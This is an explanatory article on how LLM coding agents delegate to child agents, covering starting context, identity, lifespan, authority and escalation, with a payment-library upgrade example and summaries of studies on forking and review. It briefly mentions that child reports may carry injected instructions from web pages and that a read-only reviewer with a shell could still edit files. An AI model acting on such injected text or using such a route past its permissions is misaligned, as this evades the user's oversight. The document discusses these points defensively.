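# Identity and authority of child agents in LLM delegation

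## How one AI agent hands work to another

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a model that works on a task by using tools, such as a file search, a web browser or a command line. Some agents can create other agents and give them tasks. The agent that does this is the parent agent, and the one it creates is the child agent, which many products call a "subagent". Depending on the product, the user, the software developer or the parent agent decides what information each child starts with, whether it will exist after the task, what it may do, and when it must check back with its parent.

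Coding agents, which read, write and run software on a developer's behalf, have quickly adopted delegation to child agents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March 2026 that coding agents widely support it. They have no standard way of doing it. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five that could start child agents, through five different mechanisms.

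### Model, context and harness

A model by itself can only produce text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on using agents to design rockets, describes the usual cycle. The harness passes the user's instructions to the model, runs any tool call in the model's output, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until a stopping condition is met.

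A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tools. The model has nothing else to work with except what it learned in training. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A file the agent opened at the beginning still takes up room fifty steps later, unless the harness has summarised or removed it.

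### The example: upgrading a payment library

Suppose that an online shop charges its customers' cards through a payment library, a package of code that another company maintains. A new version has come out. It renames the function that charges a card and changes the way it reports a declined payment. A developer at the shop asks an agent to carry out the upgrade, and the agent creates three children:

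- a researcher, which reads the release notes and finds every place in the shop's code that uses the library;
- a fixer, which edits those places and runs the tests;
- a reviewer, which reads the finished change and looks for mistakes, for example one that would charge a customer twice.

This is close to what vendors suggest. In OpenAI's guide to running several agents through its API, one child identifies the changes that customers will notice while another checks the migration guides. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a set-up guide for its coding agent Codex, includes sample definitions for an explorer and a reviewer that can only read files, and for a fixer told to make the smallest defensible change.

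### One delegation, step by step

The parent's model starts a child by asking the harness to run a tool, as it does for any other action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tool is called Agent, and the request includes a task message that the parent has written. Products differ in what triggers delegation. Claude Code's model can delegate unprompted when a task matches the description of an available child, whereas Codex, as OpenAI described it in mid-2026, started children only at the user's explicit request. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces harness instructions that tell the model to separate work that blocks its next step from side tasks that can run in parallel, and to decide which immediate task to do itself.

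The task message matters a great deal, because for a child that starts without the parent's conversation it may be the only account of the job. In the research system that *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes, the message is the sole channel through which a child receives context. *SemaClaw* (2026) points to a risk in this: the message is free text, not a typed contract (a fixed form that software could check), so a correct specification depends on how well the parent writes. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the message should state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. For the researcher it might read:

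> Find every call to the payment library in this repository and check it against the release notes for the new version. You may read files and the library's website. Change nothing. List each call that will stop working, with its file and line number and the release note that explains why. Your list is complete when it covers every file that loads the library. If the notes leave a case unclear, stop there and report it.

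The harness then starts the child. In Claude Code, an ordinary child receives its own standing instructions, the task message, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the code repository's state, if there is one. It does not receive the parent's conversation or the files the parent has already opened. If the developer said an hour ago that the refund code must not change, that remark will not reach the fixer unless the parent repeats it or the project's files record it.

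The child then runs the same cycle as its parent, but in its own context. It may open forty files and follow several false leads without any of that text entering the parent's context. Meanwhile, the parent can wait or work on something else.

When the child finishes, it writes a report, which the harness places in the parent's context. In the design that *LCM* (2026) describes, the parent receives only this report. This saves space but makes the child's work harder to check. *SearchSwarm* requires children to cite their sources, because a parent that has not observed the work cannot otherwise tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. Claude Code adds a header to the report stating that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user, because the child may have copied them from an unvetted web page.

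Willison's *Subagents* describes a real case in which he asked Claude Code to change how his website displays edits to a page, so that the individual characters that had changed would appear in a darker colour. Before editing any code, Claude Code, as the parent, sent a child to find the relevant code. Its message listed four things to look for (page templates, Python code, JavaScript and style rules) and suggested directories and keywords. It did not mention the darker colour, which the child did not need to know to find the code. The child's report gave the file and the lines, 139 to 202, that held the main function, which was enough for the parent to start editing.

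### Why delegate at all

One reason to delegate is to keep the parent's context small. Willison puts the usual upper limit at around 1,000,000 tokens and adds that benchmarks often report better results below 200,000. *Subagents*, OpenAI's concepts page for Codex, describes how useful information in a long conversation gets buried under logs and search results, and how performance degrades as less relevant detail accumulates. If the researcher reads forty files of 5,000 tokens each and returns a 1,000-token report, the parent's context grows by the report and the task message instead of the 200,000 tokens in the files.

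The other reason is speed. When one researcher covers the release notes and another covers the shop's code at the same time, the work takes as long as the slower of the two, plus the time the parent needs to brief them and combine their reports. This works only when neither needs the other's results. The fixer has to wait for the researcher, and the reviewer has to wait for the fixer, so splitting the upgrade among those three saves context but no time.

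Both gains have drawbacks. Every child makes its own calls to the model, and a child without the parent's conversation may spend time rediscovering what the parent had already found. Children that edit code simultaneously can also interfere with each other, so OpenAI suggests starting with parallel tasks that mostly involve reading. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests, as a rule of thumb, delegating when a task means exploring ten or more files or contains three or more independent pieces, but it gives no measurements to support those numbers. The guide recommends separate children for designing, implementing and testing, but it also recommends a single session when each step needs the full output of the one before. The two recommendations are compatible if a short report can carry everything the next stage needs, which has to be judged for each task.

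Anthropic also recommends using a child agent as a reviewer because it has not been exposed to the assumptions behind the work. Willison is less enthusiastic about specialist child agents in general. He thinks their main value is saving context, and that the parent can review its own output if it has tokens to spare.

### Tool calls, handoffs and peers

A parent agent starts a child through a tool call, but the child has more discretion than an ordinary tool. An ordinary tool runs a fixed program. For example, a file search for the name of the payment function returns the matching lines and stops. A child agent such as the researcher chooses its own searches, decides which results matter, and can misread the task. When the steps are known in advance, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a script over any model.

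A handoff transfers the conversation to another agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice of whether to use one on which agent should own the final answer to the user. In a handoff, a specialist takes control, as when an agent that sorts customer enquiries passes someone on to a refund agent. In OpenAI's software, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation by default, though developers can filter it. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction between two tools, one that delegates a sub-task and collects the result and one that lets another agent continue directly with the user. If the parent in the payment example handed the conversation to the fixer, the developer would be talking to the fixer from then on, and the fixer would decide whether to call in a reviewer.

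Delegation, by contrast, leaves the parent in charge of the rest of the job. *LCM* requires a child that wants to delegate further to state both the work it is handing off and the work it is keeping. Each level then has strictly less to do than the one above, which is meant to stop agents from passing the same job down indefinitely.

Agents can work as peers in Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" feature. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that a lead agent starts several teammates, which message each other directly, can pick up jobs from a shared list and can talk to the user without going through the lead. A child agent, by contrast, communicates mainly with the agent that started it. The distinction is blurry, because ordinary children in Claude Code can also message each other if they have names, and naming a child when the teams feature is on usually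 turns it into a teammate.

### Five decisions about every child

Whatever the product, five things have to be settled for each child, by a deliberate choice or by a default.

- Starting context: the text that the child has before it at its first step. It may begin with only its instructions and a task message (a fresh start), with a copy of the parent's whole conversation (a fork), or with something in between.
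- Identity: what makes an agent that acts tomorrow the same one that acted today. In Claude Code a stored file, the agent definition, gives the reviewer its name and instructions. Each use of that file creates a new instance, and an instance that can be resumed has an identifier that the parent can use to reach it again.
- Lifespan: when the child starts, whether it can resume after finishing, and when it ends for good. Claude Code's built-in Explore agent does one job and cannot resume; a child that the user has defined can.
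- Authority: the outcomes that the child can bring about, by whatever permitted route. This is wider than any single permission, a rule that lets an agent use a given tool or operation. A reviewer that has no editing tool but does have an unrestricted command line can still change a file by running a command.
- Route for escalation: when the child must refer a question or decision to someone else, and to whom. Claude Code withholds from all children except forks the tool for putting questions to the user, but it does pass their requests for permission on to the user. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval.

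These five decisions are independent of one another. The payment example has two more child agents, a watcher that looks for new versions and a deployer that puts the finished upgrade live, and they differ on all five.

| Decision | Watcher | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting context | Its instructions and its own notes from earlier months | A copy of the parent's whole conversation |
| Identity | The same named agent throughout | An instance that nobody will refer to again |
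| Lifespan | Years, with one short run a month | Four minutes |
| Authority | Read one web page and add to its own notes | Replace the code that takes customers' money |
| Route for escalation | Leaves a message for the developers | Stops and asks the developer if any check fails |

The watcher lasts for years but can do almost no damage, while the deployer lasts only minutes and could stop the shop from taking payments. Any one row could change without the others. The deployer could start fresh and do its job from a good task message, and the shop could keep it for the next release without giving it more power. *SemaClaw* already combines two of the settings in a similar way, giving each child a stable document that describes who it is and a working context separate from the parent's.

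Products tie some of these decisions together. In Claude Code, a fork inherits the parent's conversation and exact set of tools, so choosing the child's starting context also determines its permissions. Giving a child persistent memory automatically turns on the tools for reading, writing and editing files, because the child needs them to keep its notes. If a developer deliberately left the reviewer without editing tools but now wants it to remember past upgrades, they have to check that setting again.

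## What a child agent should know when it starts

A child agent's starting context affects how accurately it works, how much it costs to run and how well it can check its parent's work. In the payment upgrade, the fixer needs to know what the developer and the parent have already decided. The reviewer's job is to catch mistakes in those decisions, so the same information could make it worse at that job.

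### Fresh start, fork and curated handoff

In a fresh start, a child's context holds its own instructions, a task message and any standing material the harness gives every child, such as the project's instruction files. In a fork, it holds the parent's instructions and entire conversation so far, plus a new task message. In a curated handoff, it holds what a fresh child would have, plus a selection of the parent's findings. The security paper *When Child Inherits* (2026) defines these options as no, full and partial inheritance of the parent's memory, respectively.

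Suppose again that the developer has told the parent to leave the refund code alone, and that the researcher has reported fourteen calls that the new version will break. A fixer that starts fresh with the message "upgrade the payment library and run the tests" has neither fact, while a forked fixer has both somewhere in a long record of logs and abandoned ideas. In a curated handoff, the parent would put both facts in the task message and leave out the rest of the record. A curated handoff can therefore look like a fresh start from the outside, because the difference is in what the parent wrote in the message.

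In Claude Code, a child that is not a fork starts with its instructions, the task message, a snapshot of the repository and the project's instruction files, unless its definition switches those files off. Its instructions come from its definition, plus details of its environment such as the working directory, and do not include Claude Code's own general instructions. According to Anthropic, the child can also receive the full text of up to 32 skills (packages of reusable instructions) named in its definition. If the session has other named agents and the child has the tool for messaging them, it also receives a list of those agents.

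The built-in Explore and Plan agents skip the project files and the repository snapshot, which keeps them fast and cheap. If one of those files contains a rule that matters to the search, such as a directory to ignore, the parent agent has to repeat it in the task message. Ordinary child agents don't receive the notes Claude Code keeps for the main conversation or the user's chosen output style.

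A fork in Claude Code inherits its parent's instructions, model, conversation and tools. Like any other child, it returns only its final result. A user can start a fork with a command, and in "fork mode" Claude can also start one unprompted. Anthropic turned fork mode on by default, first for interactive terminal sessions and later everywhere.

*Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes how Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source harness, uses a setting in each agent definition to control what the child receives. Under "isolated", the default, the child receives only the task description that the parent wrote. Under "fork", the harness copies the parent's whole state, including the conversation. It removes the tool call that started the child and puts the task description into a user message, along with a fixed preamble that explains the child's role. Without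 the preamble, the child would read a conversation in which it appears to be the parent. Codex's forking code, which *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reproduces, similarly takes a snapshot of the parent's history, creates a new thread from it and then sends the task.

Some systems give curated handoffs a fixed form. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, a new agent starts by reading short files on the handoff, the current state, the decisions made and the open tasks. It does not read the full log by default, but it can request selected parts. The system treats the conversation as evidence and keeps decisions separately, each with its reasons and sources. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines every child by four fields: an instruction, a curated context, a set of tools and a model. The parent fills in all four each time it delegates, and the child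 works only from the instruction and the curated context.

A child can also look things up after it has started. *LCM* stores every message of a session word for word and gives children tools to search that store and to expand a summary into the original messages. The parent cannot expand summaries, because the recovered text could fill its context. Such a child can start with little context and still find out what the developer said about refunds, provided something prompts it to look.

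### Continuity for a fixer

Bengre and Curme recommend forking for a worker that continues something the parent has begun, such as a fixer that starts after the parent has traced an error to a particular function. Their sample task message is an instruction to update the retry logic "based on the timeout issue we identified". A forked fixer has the earlier conversation in which the issue was identified, but a fixer started fresh would have to repeat the diagnosis or guess.

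Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has made a broader case for continuity. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an interview on jxnl.co, compares splitting a coding task among agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost. The fixer in the payment example faces this risk because the parent compresses the developer's explanation of the refund restriction into half a sentence and leaves out the reason for it. A fork avoids this compression.

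Bengre and Curme also fork a "memorizer", a child that picks out decisions and preferences worth keeping. It works on the conversation itself, so a summary from the parent would defeat the purpose. But they start researchers in isolation, because a question such as whether an interface changed between two versions makes sense without the conversation. Forking several researchers to run in parallel would give each one a copy of a history it doesn't need.

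### Independence for a reviewer

Bengre and Curme recommend isolating reviewers. A reviewer that has read the parent's diagnosis may take it as a starting point and judge the work by it. Similarly, Cognition's coding and reviewing agents deliberately share no context beforehand, according to ZenML's summary of the company's practice. Cognition reasons that an agent's performance depends on its context, so a reviewer with a clean context can go deeper into areas that the coding agent did not fully explore.

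The experimental support is weaker than the advice suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of reported problems that were planted errors with the share of planted errors the reviewer found.

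| What the reviewer had before it | F1 score | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished piece only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| The whole conversation that produced it | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| The original request and the finished piece | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Across repeated runs, the fresh reviewer's only advantage that held up was over a second review in the same session. Its leads over a single review in the same session and over a fresh reviewer that also had the original request were too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier version of the paper had claimed all three advantages, but Song withdrew two of them after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. Song also notes that a difference in review language complicates the comparison with the second review.

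The reviewers in all four conditions missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The test is also weak evidence about mistakes that only someone familiar with the request could recognise. If the fixer changes the refund code and the change works, a reviewer that does not know about the restriction has no reason to object. A sensible brief for the reviewer would contain the requirements and the finished change, but leave out the parent's explanation of why the change is right.

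A fresh reviewer usually runs on the same model as the agent it is checking, which also limits its independence. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compares a model reviewing its own answers with a reviewer from another model family. Self-review detected more errors than any other arrangement but produced no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. These wrong rejections did little damage only because the model that had written the answers left 15 of the 18 unchanged. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while the reviewer from the other family needed 2.3. In Claude Code, a fork keeps the parent's model, but a developer can name a different Claude model in the definition of an ordinary child. Switching to another model from the same company is still a smaller change than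 the study tested.

Fork mode can make a check less independent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that Claude may respond to a request for a check by forking, so the reviewer starts with a copy of the conversation that produced the work. Mentioning a defined reviewer with the @ sign guarantees that it runs, and a permission setting can stop Claude from forking at all. But the parent still writes the reviewer's task message, which can include the parent's assumptions. For example, "confirm that all fourteen calls now work" assumes that there are only fourteen.

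### Rereading files or reusing the parent's cache

A fresh child often reopens files that its parent has already read. A fork already has their contents, because its first request begins with the parent's instructions, tool list and conversation. This can also make a fork cheap to run. With prompt caching, the provider stores the intermediate results of processing a text, and if a later request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and charges less for that part. Anthropic states that a fork therefore costs less than a fresh child when the task needs the same context.

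The payment upgrade shows how far this goes. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Assume that:

- a fresh child's instructions, project files and task message take 5,000 tokens;
- the findings in a curated handoff take another 1,000;
- a fork's task message takes 1,000;
- the shop has forty relevant files of 5,000 tokens each, and ten of them need changes;
- the parent's conversation is 20,000 tokens long when the researcher starts, 80,000 when the fixer starts (by then the parent has opened the ten files) and 85,000 when the reviewer starts;
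- cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones.

The first three columns of numbers give the size of each child's context after the child has read what it needs. The last column gives the cost of the fork's context as a multiple of the cost of one new token.

| Child | Fresh start | Curated handoff | Fork | Cost of the fork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 205,000 | 206,000 | 221,000 | 203,000 |
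| Fixer | 205,000 | 56,000 | 81,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewer | 55,000 | 56,000 | 136,000 | 59,500 |

The choice between a fork and a fresh agent barely matters for the researcher, which has to read forty files either way, but it matters a great deal for the fixer. A fresh fixer has to repeat the whole search unless it is given the researcher's list, in which case it reads ten files. A forked fixer reads none, and costs the equivalent of 9,000 tokens instead of 56,000. The reviewer gains nothing from a fork, because the fixer has changed the ten files since the parent opened them. A forked reviewer would have to read the new versions and would still have the old ones in its context.

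The fork's price advantage shrinks as the fixer works, because each further call to the model processes the whole context again, mostly at the cached price. At a tenth of the normal price, the fork's larger context adds the equivalent of 2,500 full-price tokens to every call, which uses up its initial saving of 47,000 after about nineteen calls. A curated handoff would be cheaper for jobs longer than that. If the cache had expired before the fork started, the fork would cost more from the beginning. A fresh or curated child can also run on a cheaper model, which is not included in this count.

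### Smaller contexts, more tokens in total

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent gives part of a long task to a fresh child instead of doing it in its own context. The experiment used skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. In one arm, the agent loaded a skill's instructions into its own context and followed them. In the other, the harness started a child with those instructions, a task and any input the parent supplied, and the parent received only the child's final message.

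The tasks came from SkillsBench, a set of 87 long tasks with human-written skills. With those skills, loading the instructions into the agent's own context worked at least as well as delegating to child agents on every model tested. Most of the skills described useful knowledge but didn't specify what input the job required or what it should produce, so a parent that delegated the job had to work out what the child needed.

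The researchers then produced new skills with explicit contracts for 64 of the tasks. One converts a security scanner's report into table rows. Its contract specifies the inputs, which are the report's location, the severity filter and the required columns, and the output, which is a list of records with eight named fields. With these skills, children did better than a single context, reversing the earlier result. Smaller models gained the most. The children's advantage also held up better when the researchers lengthened the initial context with irrelevant tools.

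Peak context is the largest amount of text that any one context holds during a task. For the stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, using children lowered it on more than 80% of the tasks. For weaker models, the reduction was smaller, and peak context sometimes rose. The paper attributes this to single-context runs in which the model gave up early, so the context never grew long. But using children took substantially more tokens in total, because each child needed information that the parent already had.

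The new skills came from successful attempts at the same tasks, so whoever wrote them already had a record of what each step required. The comparison is still fair because both arms used the same skills, but a parent facing an unfamiliar task has no such record. The shop is in a better position because it upgrades libraries regularly. It could write a contract listing what the fixer needs (the affected calls, the release notes and the files that must not change) and what it must return (the edited files and the test results). The parent would then fill in this list whenever it delegates.

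In a smaller test with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the agent did best when general skills, which direct it to more specific ones, stayed in the parent's context and only the specific skills ran in children. This fits the main result, that a fresh start suits work with clear boundaries and that many parts of a real project lack them.

### What happens when a child inherits an outdated conclusion

A parent's conversation contains its mistakes as well as its findings. Early in the upgrade, the parent might conclude that the new library returns an error code when a card is declined. An hour later it reads the release notes properly and finds that the library raises an exception instead, which the shop's code has to catch. A fork inherits both conclusions. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether a child in this position follows the correct one.

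Each task gave the child enough evidence to work out the answer on its own. In one example, the child had to choose the category with the highest total from a list of purchases: groceries of $40 and $30, and dining of $50, $25 and $40. The correct answer is dining. The useful note from the parent was that dining had the highest total. The outdated note was that groceries did, which had been true before the later dining purchases.

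They compared three policies:

- RESET, a fresh start: the evidence only.
- SELECTIVE, a curated handoff: the evidence and the useful note.
- FULL, a fork: the evidence, the useful note and between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated note.

The main benchmark consisted of adding and counting tasks, with 4,800 test instances for each model. It tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). The researchers included a type of task only if every model solved between 40% and 90% of the instances from the evidence alone, so that each model could do the task but its score could still rise or fall.

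In this design, the benefit of inheritance, B, is the accuracy under SELECTIVE minus the accuracy under RESET, which measures how much the useful note raises accuracy. The penalty, P, is the accuracy under SELECTIVE minus the accuracy under FULL, which measures how much the outdated copies lower it. Forking therefore changes accuracy by B − P compared with starting fresh. The results with 32 copies of the outdated note were as follows.

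| Model | Accuracy, fresh start | Benefit B | Penalty P | Net effect of forking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 4B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.03 | +0.15 |
| 8B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.02 | +0.13 |

The 1.7B model lost 19 percentage points when it inherited the parent's notes (95% confidence interval 12 to 25). The two larger models gained, and a 14B model added later gained 20 points. The smallest model neither gained nor lost overall, because the useful note helped it about as much as the outdated ones hurt it. Hu and Ramachandran call the range of model sizes in which forking does net harm a "danger band".

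The harm from outdated notes depended heavily on how often they were repeated. With one copy of the outdated note, the 1.7B model still scored 24 points higher than with a fresh start. The net effect turned negative at eight copies, and the negative effect was statistically significant only at 32. To check whether the length of the notes was causing the harm, the researchers replaced the outdated copies with neutral text of the same length, and the model gained 33 points. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not remove the harm.

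A parent does not normally repeat one wrong sentence 32 times, so a more natural version of the experiment had a parent model work through part of the evidence, write a note with running totals, and then write a correction after receiving the rest. The child inherited both notes. A single copy of the outdated note lowered the 1.7B model's score by 17 points, and 32 copies lowered it by 43. The 4B and 8B models showed no significant loss. In a separate variant, a brief note without the totals did no net harm to any model, which suggests that an outdated conclusion is more harmful when it comes with its working.

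The position of the notes also mattered. The 1.7B model did worse when the outdated copies came last in its context, but gained 14 points when they came first. Hu and Ramachandran defend the harmful order as realistic because an agent's latest working summary may still contain an old conclusion, which can happen when a harness keeps rewriting the summary. But a plain copy of a conversation is chronological, with the mistake before its correction, so it is closer to the order that did no harm. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inheriting a badly maintained summary than against forking a conversation in which the parent has clearly corrected itself.

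Curation (SELECTIVE) beat forking (FULL) on all three datasets. With 32 outdated copies, it scored 21.1 points higher on the artificial adding and counting tasks. It scored 10.4 points higher on MuSiQue and 6.8 higher on HotpotQA, two public sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Most of the gains came from the weaker models. On the adding and counting tasks, the 1.7B model gained 50 points, while the 4B and 8B models gained 2 or 3. On the two public datasets, forking did not make any model significantly less accurate than a fresh start, so the evidence that forking does net harm comes from the adding and counting tasks.

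The researchers in this experiment knew which note was correct and passed on only that one, so the gains are an upper limit. A real parent agent has to decide which of its conclusions are still current, using the same judgement that produced the outdated ones.

### Do stronger models make forking safe?

The Qwen3 results could be taken to mean that forking is a problem only for small models. The 4B and 8B models were more accurate when forked than when started fresh, even with 128 copies of the outdated note. They still resisted the outdated notes when Hu and Ramachandran made their counting tasks harder, so that their accuracy matched that of the 1.7B model on easier ones. At a fresh-start accuracy of about 0.86, forking lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14. Success at the task therefore doesn't explain the larger models' resistance.

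In another part of the experiment, the researchers removed the useful note and left the child with the evidence and 32 copies of the outdated note. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.10 for the 4B model and from 0.84 to 0.06 for the 8B model, and both followed the outdated note in at least 90% of cases. The smaller models also lost accuracy. This shows that the larger models had been comparing the two conflicting notes and choosing the right one. Without the useful note, they followed the outdated one, even though the evidence was enough to refute it.

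This matters for forks because a parent often has not noticed its mistake. If the parent still believes that the new library returns an error code for a declined card, its conversation contains no correction, and a forked fixer is in much the same position as the models without the useful note. A curated handoff has the same weakness, because a parent that writes its wrong conclusion into the task message leaves out everything that might have contradicted it. Only a fresh child that receives the release notes and no conclusion avoids the problem, but it has to work out the answer again.

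Task difficulty also matters. In a partial repeat of the experiment with Meta's Llama models, the 8B version resisted outdated notes on counting tasks at every level of difficulty, but lost 14 points on a harder version of the adding tasks, where its fresh-start accuracy was 0.43. People give stronger models harder work, so a model that is reliable on a benchmark may still rely on an inherited conclusion when checking it would take effort. On MuSiQue, the Qwen3 8B model chose the outdated answer 27% of the time with 32 copies.

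None of these models is close to those that run Claude Code or Codex. The largest had 14 billion parameters because the researchers' hardware could not hold a bigger one. Ruan and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. Their system curates each child's context. With Gemini 3 Flash, it solved an average of 71.6% of tasks on the first attempt across three benchmarks, while the best competing harness solved 49.5% with the same model. With DeepSeek V3.2, the lead was much smaller, at 58.4% to 54.8%. Their system also divides tasks and chooses tools differently from its competitors, so it is unclear from these results how much of the lead comes from curation.

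On current evidence, a stronger model makes a fork safer when the conversation contains both a mistake and its correction. It protects much less against uncorrected mistakes, and it does not make a fork an independent reviewer. It also does not help with malicious text in the conversation the fork copies, or with corrections the parent makes after the child has started.

For the payment upgrade, the researcher can start fresh with the question and the release notes. The fixer needs a curated handoff, or a fork if the job is short and the parent has already opened the right files. The fixer's brief should state the current conclusion ("a declined card now raises an exception; the earlier note about error codes was wrong"), because the experiment gives no reason to expect that the release notes alone would correct a false impression. The reviewer should start fresh, preferably on a different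 model, with the requirements, the release notes and the finished change.

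## What makes a child the same agent over time

A week after the payment upgrade, the library's maintainers publish a correction, and the developer asks for "the same reviewer as last time". Claude Code could bring back the reviewer that checked the upgrade, along with everything it read, or start a new one from the same file. Either would be the same reviewer in some sense, because a child agent's features can last or change independently.

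### Six meanings of "the same child"

- Agent definition: the stored name, instructions and tool list. Two children are the same in this sense if they started from the same file. A definition is useful for getting the same kind of work again.
- Instance identifier: a code that the harness assigns to one particular child. It is useful for addressing, because a message sent to it can reach only that child.
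- Conversation history: the record of what the child read, did and concluded. It is useful for continuing unfinished work.
- Memory store: notes that outlast a conversation, such as a directory of files. It is useful for learning from one task to the next, and several instances can share it.
- Model: the trained model that produces the child's output. It is useful for predicting how well the child will do.
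- Credential: a key or token that another system checks before it accepts a request. It is useful for attributing acts outside the harness. If the fixer and the deployer both use the developer's key, the payment provider's logs cannot tell them apart.

An agent has a durable identity if one or more of these features outlasts a single task, so that people can attach later work, memory or blame to it. The watcher in the payment example keeps its definition and notes for years. But each month it starts as a new instance with an empty history, and it will probably run on several models over the years.

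Names can cause confusion because Claude Code uses them at two levels. Every definition has a name, and when the agent teams feature is on, Claude can also name a particular child to message it later.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code identifies an agent definition only by the name written in its file, regardless of the file's subfolder. If two files in the same agents directory declare the same name, Claude Code loads only one, depending on the order in which the computer reads them. If nested project directories each define a "reviewer", Claude Code uses the one closest to the current working directory. After a developer edits a definition, the next child started from it normally has the new instructions, so a "reviewer" can keep its name even if its job changes completely.

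### Five hard cases

The table compares a child before and after an event, or two children with each other. It leaves out credentials, which depend on what the shop has issued.

| Case | Definition | Identifier | History | Memory store | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A finished child resumes | Same | Same | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| A new child takes an old name | Can differ | Different | Different | Can differ | Can differ |
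| A fork and its parent | Same instructions | Different | Same up to the fork | Same notes, if the parent had loaded them | Same |
| A child changes model during its run | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Two instances share a memory directory | Same | Different | Different | Same | Can differ |

When Claude messages a finished child, the child starts running again under its old identifier, with the tools from its first run and all its previous tool calls, results and reasoning. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own programs on this software, a program that resumes a child must reopen the same session and, if the child came from a custom definition, supply the same definition again. The identifier is therefore useful only with its session, and only until Claude Code deletes the transcript, by default after 30 days.

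A matching identifier doesn't guarantee a complete history. Before version 2.1.304 of Claude Code, a child could lose the record of its most recent work if Claude messaged it right after it finished. A complete history can also be out of date. The resumed reviewer has last week's version of the refund code in its context, and may check the correction against that version unless the new message includes an instruction to reread the files.

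Reusing a name is riskier. If Claude names a child "reviewer" and later gives another child the same name, a question like "did you check partial refunds?" could reach an agent that never saw the earlier work but can still answer confidently. To prevent this, Claude Code rejects the message if the name now refers to a newer agent than the one it reached earlier in the conversation, and reports which agent the name now reaches. Claude can still contact the earlier child by its identifier while that child is running.

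This check covers only the current conversation, and clearing the conversation resets it. Names are also less durable than identifiers. When a developer restarts Claude Code and resumes a session, a child's name still works only if Claude assigned it in the main conversation after that conversation was last summarised to save space. Otherwise, Claude has to message the child by its identifier. Doing so once makes the name work again, unless a newer child has taken it.

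History is a poor way to tell agents apart because a fork starts with its parent's history. If that history made the fork the same agent as its parent, two forks of one conversation would also be the same agent, even if one edited the refund code and the other didn't. Their shared history shows where both came from, but not which one made the edit. Claude Code treats each fork as a separate child.

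A child can change models partway through its work. A developer can give Claude Code a list of fallback models, and if the child's own model becomes unavailable, Claude Code switches the child to the first one on the list that accepts the request. The child continues from where it was, and its report opens with a notice that it finished on a fallback model. It is still the same child for the purpose of continuing the work, but it may not be for the purpose of judging the report, because the developer's confidence in the child may rest on what the original model could do.

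Instances of the same child can also run on different models even when nothing fails. By default, a child whose definition doesn't specify a model runs on the model of the agent that started it. The same reviewer could run on Opus when the main conversation starts it, and on Haiku, a cheaper and faster model, when a child running on Haiku starts it.

Instances of the same definition can share notes through its memory field, which gives them a directory that persists across conversations. Each instance starts with instructions for using the directory and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main notes file, whichever is shorter. Claude Code allows 20 children to run at once by default, so two instances could write to the same notes simultaneously, a case Anthropic's guide doesn't cover.

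The usual risk with a shared file is a lost update. For example, both reviewers read the notes, one adds a warning about partial refunds, and the other then saves a version based on the older text, which deletes the warning. Anthropic recommends keeping the notes with the project, where a team can share them through version control. Version control would expose conflicting edits from two developers' machines, but not necessarily a lost update on one machine. *SemaClaw* gives each agent its own memory, so concurrent agents cannot overwrite each other's notes, but they also do not learn from each other.

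### Does accumulated knowledge need a durable agent?

One argument for durable identity is that agents learn as they work. The fixer may discover that the shop's payment tests hang unless a test server is running, and the next fixer will need to know this. If that knowledge disappears when the fixer ends, the shop has a reason to keep the fixer.

This argument depends on the knowledge existing only in the fixer's history. But the fixer could write it to a memory directory, or a developer could add it to the definition, and every later instance would start with it. So the question is whether continuing the same agent has any benefit beyond keeping the record.

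*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of carrying information through StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's semester. StuLife has 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. Of these, 939 count towards the score, and 207 of those require the agent to recall something from more than 50 tasks earlier. Every method used the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the researchers ran each one three times.

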